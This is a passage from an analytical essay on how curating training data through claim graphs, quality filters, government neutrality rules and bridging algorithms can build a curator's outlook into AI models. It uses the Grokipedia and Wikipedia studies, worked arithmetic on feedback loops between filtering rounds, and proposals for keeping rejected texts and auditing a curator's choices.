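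The two encyclopedias also trust different sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reports the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis's finding that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cite sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's own. This comparison uses one curator's list to judge another curator. It shows a real difference in outlook, but it is evidence of inaccuracy only if the list tracks accuracy.

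Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) avoided that list in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They had four models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world, using a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. Political scientists had already scored the politicians' parties on nine subjects, such as economic policy and immigration, so the models didn't have to classify anyone as right-wing.

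All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote it. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and those whose party was one standard deviation further right scored 0.22 points higher. Wikipedia was slightly more favorable to politicians whose parties supported gay rights and immigration. Nobody has compared these ratings with human ones. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, but when the researchers removed the definition in a test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

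The models agreed much less about how many articles were biased. Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. A curator who kept only neutral articles would therefore get very different collections:

| Judge | Grokipedia articles kept | Wikipedia articles kept | Grokipedia's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 212 | 484 | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 1,173 | 1,250 | 48% |

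The choice of judge affects which data is kept, as a hidden threshold would. A curator could use either model in good faith and never learn what the other would have kept.

Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its own training corpus would be harder to check than Grokipedia, because readers couldn't compare the result with the original. Ngo reports that Musk argued any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". He may be right, but a rewritten corpus would contain Grok's mistakes in place of some of the old ones. Neither Musk nor the company, now called SpaceXAI, appears to have published an account of carrying out the plan.

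### Government rules

The US federal government has set rules for the language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, implements an order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool.

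Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The Department of Energy's May letter, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), describes both principles as ones agencies must enforce.

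The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further in its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft described diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that developers may not program a system to favour, and it let the government assess systems and suspend their use. After industry objected, GSA put a heavily revised clause out for comment in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

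These principles apply to a model's answers, so a developer could follow them without changing its training data. But a developer who used a claim graph to comply would need a list of what counts as ideology. A government that names one position as dogma has supplied part of that list, and the next government could name a different position.

China regulates training data directly. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, developers must make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and services must uphold "core socialist values". Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, developers were to sample each source before collecting it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful, which includes content that violates those values. A national standard on the subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect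 in November 2025.

Rejecting a whole source also discards its acceptable pages and the facts in them. The requirement for accuracy can conflict with the requirement for political values, for instance over a well-documented event that the government doesn't want people to discuss. A claim graph with the government's sources as its seed set would hide this conflict by scoring the event as doubtful.

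### Whose writing quality filters favour

A filter can favour some people's views without anyone intending it. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 kept web pages that resembled a set of reference texts, including Wikipedia and books. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. They also found that its scores did not correspond to how factual a text was.

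*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million descriptions that website owners had written about themselves. Some quality filters mostly selected certain topics, and some language filters missed English text from certain parts of the world.

Both studies tested older filters, so current ones may favour different writers. But a curator usually applies a claim graph to text that has already passed such a filter. If the filter removed a village newsletter because of its style, and that newsletter gave the correct date of the bridge, the graph will show no contradiction between the remaining pages.

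### The feedback loop

A slight preference can grow if a curator filters the same data repeatedly. Suppose a collection is evenly split on a question, and a judging model keeps 90% of the texts that agree with it and 70% of the rest. Each round multiplies the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing texts by 0.9/0.7, so after n rounds the agreeing share is

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.7ⁿ).

| Rounds | Agreeing texts | Share of the collection left |
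|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 78% | 38% |
| 10 | 93% | 19% |

A curator who checked only the latest round would see nothing alarming, because in every round the judge keeps most of the texts on both sides.

The compounding stops if the curator goes back to the raw text in each round. The judge then starts from an even split every time, and the agreeing share stays at 56% unless the judge itself drifts, which might happen if the curator trains each new judge on the previous round's output.

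How far the agreeing share rises depends on how strongly the judge responds to its training data. Suppose the judge always keeps 90% of agreeing texts, and the percentage of disagreeing texts it keeps is 1.4 times their share in the data it learned from. It then keeps 70% of disagreeing texts in the first round and 61% in the second, when the agreeing share reaches 60%. That share then rises slowly and levels off at about 64%. But if each new judge favours agreeing texts by another factor of 9/7, the result is the same as filtering the filtered text. By the tenth round, the judge keeps only 7% of disagreeing texts and the agreeing share is again 93%.

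Research on models that learn from other models' text supports the advice to keep the raw data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models partly on their predecessors' output. The models got steadily worse when generated text replaced the original data, but not when the researchers added it to the original data. The researchers measured how well the models fit real data. They did not test whether the models' opinions narrowed.

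Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues studied opinions more directly in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with more confidence, and then learn from people who have adopted these more confident beliefs. In simulations, this loop could entrench a false belief. In real conversations with GPT models, they also found that the diversity of what users wrote dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but the drops could also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or changed what people used the models for.

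Grokipedia has some parts of such a loop. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, Grok's own systems had submitted 57.8% of all edit requests, which Grok then reviewed. Grok accepted about two-thirds of these requests and 70% of people's, according to CJR, so the early figures don't suggest that it favours its own. It may still make the same mistake when it reviews an edit as when it suggests one. The comparison *What did Elon change?* (2025) also found that some articles cite conversations with Grok as sources.

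Other AI systems also spread the site's claims. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of other AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. If people publish those answers, the next developer's "raw" web text will already contain some of Grok's judgements. A curator can keep an older copy of the web for comparison, but that copy won't cover anything recent.

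### Whether open choices are better than hidden ones

Supporters of claim graphs can reply that every dataset reflects someone's choices, and that a claim graph at least makes them explicit. They are right about ordinary filters, which leave those choices implicit. It took a research team to discover which school newspapers the GPT-3 filter preferred, but Temiz named his reference models, so anyone can criticise them.

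Outsiders can inspect a curator's choices only if the curator publishes them, and developers have resisted disclosing much less than that. A California law requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The company's appeal was pending in July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

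A high-level summary wouldn't reveal a curator's outlook. Outsiders would need the seed set, the evidence collection, the thresholds and a random sample of rejected texts with the reasons for each rejection. They could then change one setting at a time and see which rejected texts would be accepted. In the lorry example, they could swap the two reliabilities to see how much the result depends on them.

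The records also have to stay the same. Grokipedia publishes a log of suggested edits, but after a mass rewrite in March 2026, many edits it had listed as accepted were listed as rejected. DiResta and Robertson found several whose changes still seemed to be in the articles. Anyone who used the log to measure which suggestions Grok tends to accept would have got the wrong answer.

The reply also leaves out a difference in scale. Ten developers with ten crude filters will probably make different mistakes, so a text that one of them drops may survive in another's data. If all ten adopt the same claim graph, a text it wrongly excludes will be missing from all ten datasets, even though the published rules make the mistake easier to find.

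### Several curators and bridging

Using more than one curator can slow the feedback loop, depending on how they differ. Suppose a text stays if either of two judges accepts it, and their decisions on any one text are independent. If both judges have the same preference as before, the pair keeps 1 − 0.1² = 99% of agreeing texts and 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the others. After ten rounds, the agreeing share is 70%, compared with 93% with one judge. If the second judge has the opposite preference, the pair keeps 97% of the texts on both sides, and the split stays even.

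So two curators with opposite views help more than two with the same view. But more false texts get through, because one lenient curator is enough to admit a text. Someone also has to choose the curators, so that person's outlook still enters the data, though less strongly.

Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to misleading posts, tries to find agreement between people who usually disagree. Methods of this kind are known as bridging. According to X's published guide, its algorithm predicts a user's rating of a note as

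μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note).

Here μ is the overall average and i(user) is how generous the user generally is. The two f values are positions on a scale that the program works out from past ratings and that often resembles the political left and right. i(note) is the part of the note's rating that the other terms can't explain. In the basic version, X shows a note if i(note) reaches 0.40.

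Suppose there are two camps, at +1 and −1, and a typical user's rating is 0.5 before the note's own terms, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful. If everyone in the first camp likes a note and nobody in the second does, f(note) = 0.5 and i(note) = 0 explain the ratings perfectly, so the note fails. Ten times as many raters in the first camp wouldn't change this, but would easily win a majority vote. If 95% of both camps like a note, i(note) is 0.45 and it passes. (The real program also shrinks these values slightly to avoid reading too much into a few ratings.)

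Bridging could help decide what counts as settled in a claim graph. If hauliers and residents both accept the load test, the curator can treat its result as a fact. But bridging measures acceptability, so a curator who relied on it would accept a mistake that both camps share, such as 1931, and reject a true claim that one camp refuses to accept. If the curator deleted claims that failed bridging, any well-organised camp could get an unwelcome fact removed. It would be safer to keep both sides of such a claim, with the evidence for each, although a camp could still make a settled fact look unsettled.

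Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to the whole internet. Language models would write them, and classifiers would predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful. The research group estimates a cost of one to ten cents per tweet. At the same price per claim, annotating the 27 billion claims estimated earlier for a pretraining corpus would cost between $270 million and $2.7 billion. Forethought recognises that the classifiers would also need regular checks against real readers. Without them, the system would rely on a model's idea of what each camp believes instead of the judgments of people in those camps.

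### Keeping dissent and checking later outcomes

A curator can later rescore a rejected text, such as early evidence on airborne covid, only if the text is still available. Storing it with its source, date and reason for rejection costs little compared with training a model.

Forethought's sketch of provenance tracing describes what such a record could contain. Like the provenance graph of Zhang and colleagues, it would trace each claim to its origin. A program would also look for groups of sources that cite one another in a circle. People could endorse or object to individual links, and the database would keep earlier versions. Forethought warns that errors could accumulate when a program uses language models at every step. It has published designs for such a system but no measurements.

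The model can learn from stored dissent only if some of it also enters the training data. For example, the data could include a sentence saying that a laboratory paid by a haulage firm judged the bridge safe and that the council's engineer disagreed. Both curators could accept that sentence, whether or not they think the bridge is safe.

An auditor could use later events to check a curator's rejections without relying on anyone's agreement. Forethought suggests a similar check for public figures, which involves dating their statements and comparing their predictions with what happened. Suppose the auditor takes 200 rejected claims that later evidence has settled, 100 popular with residents and 100 with hauliers. If 10 of the residents' claims and 30 of the hauliers' turn out to be true, the filter was probably too strict with hauliers, since the difference of 20 percentage points is well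 outside the margin of error of about 11.

The auditor should also check the claims that the curator accepted. Hauliers might make more true claims, in which case even a fair filter would wrongly reject more of their claims. Someone outside the curator's organisation should choose the sample and decide when a claim is settled. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust, but two users with different lists could then get opposite verdicts on the same curator.

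No audit can settle a value judgement, so the weight of the opinion column will remain the curator's decision.
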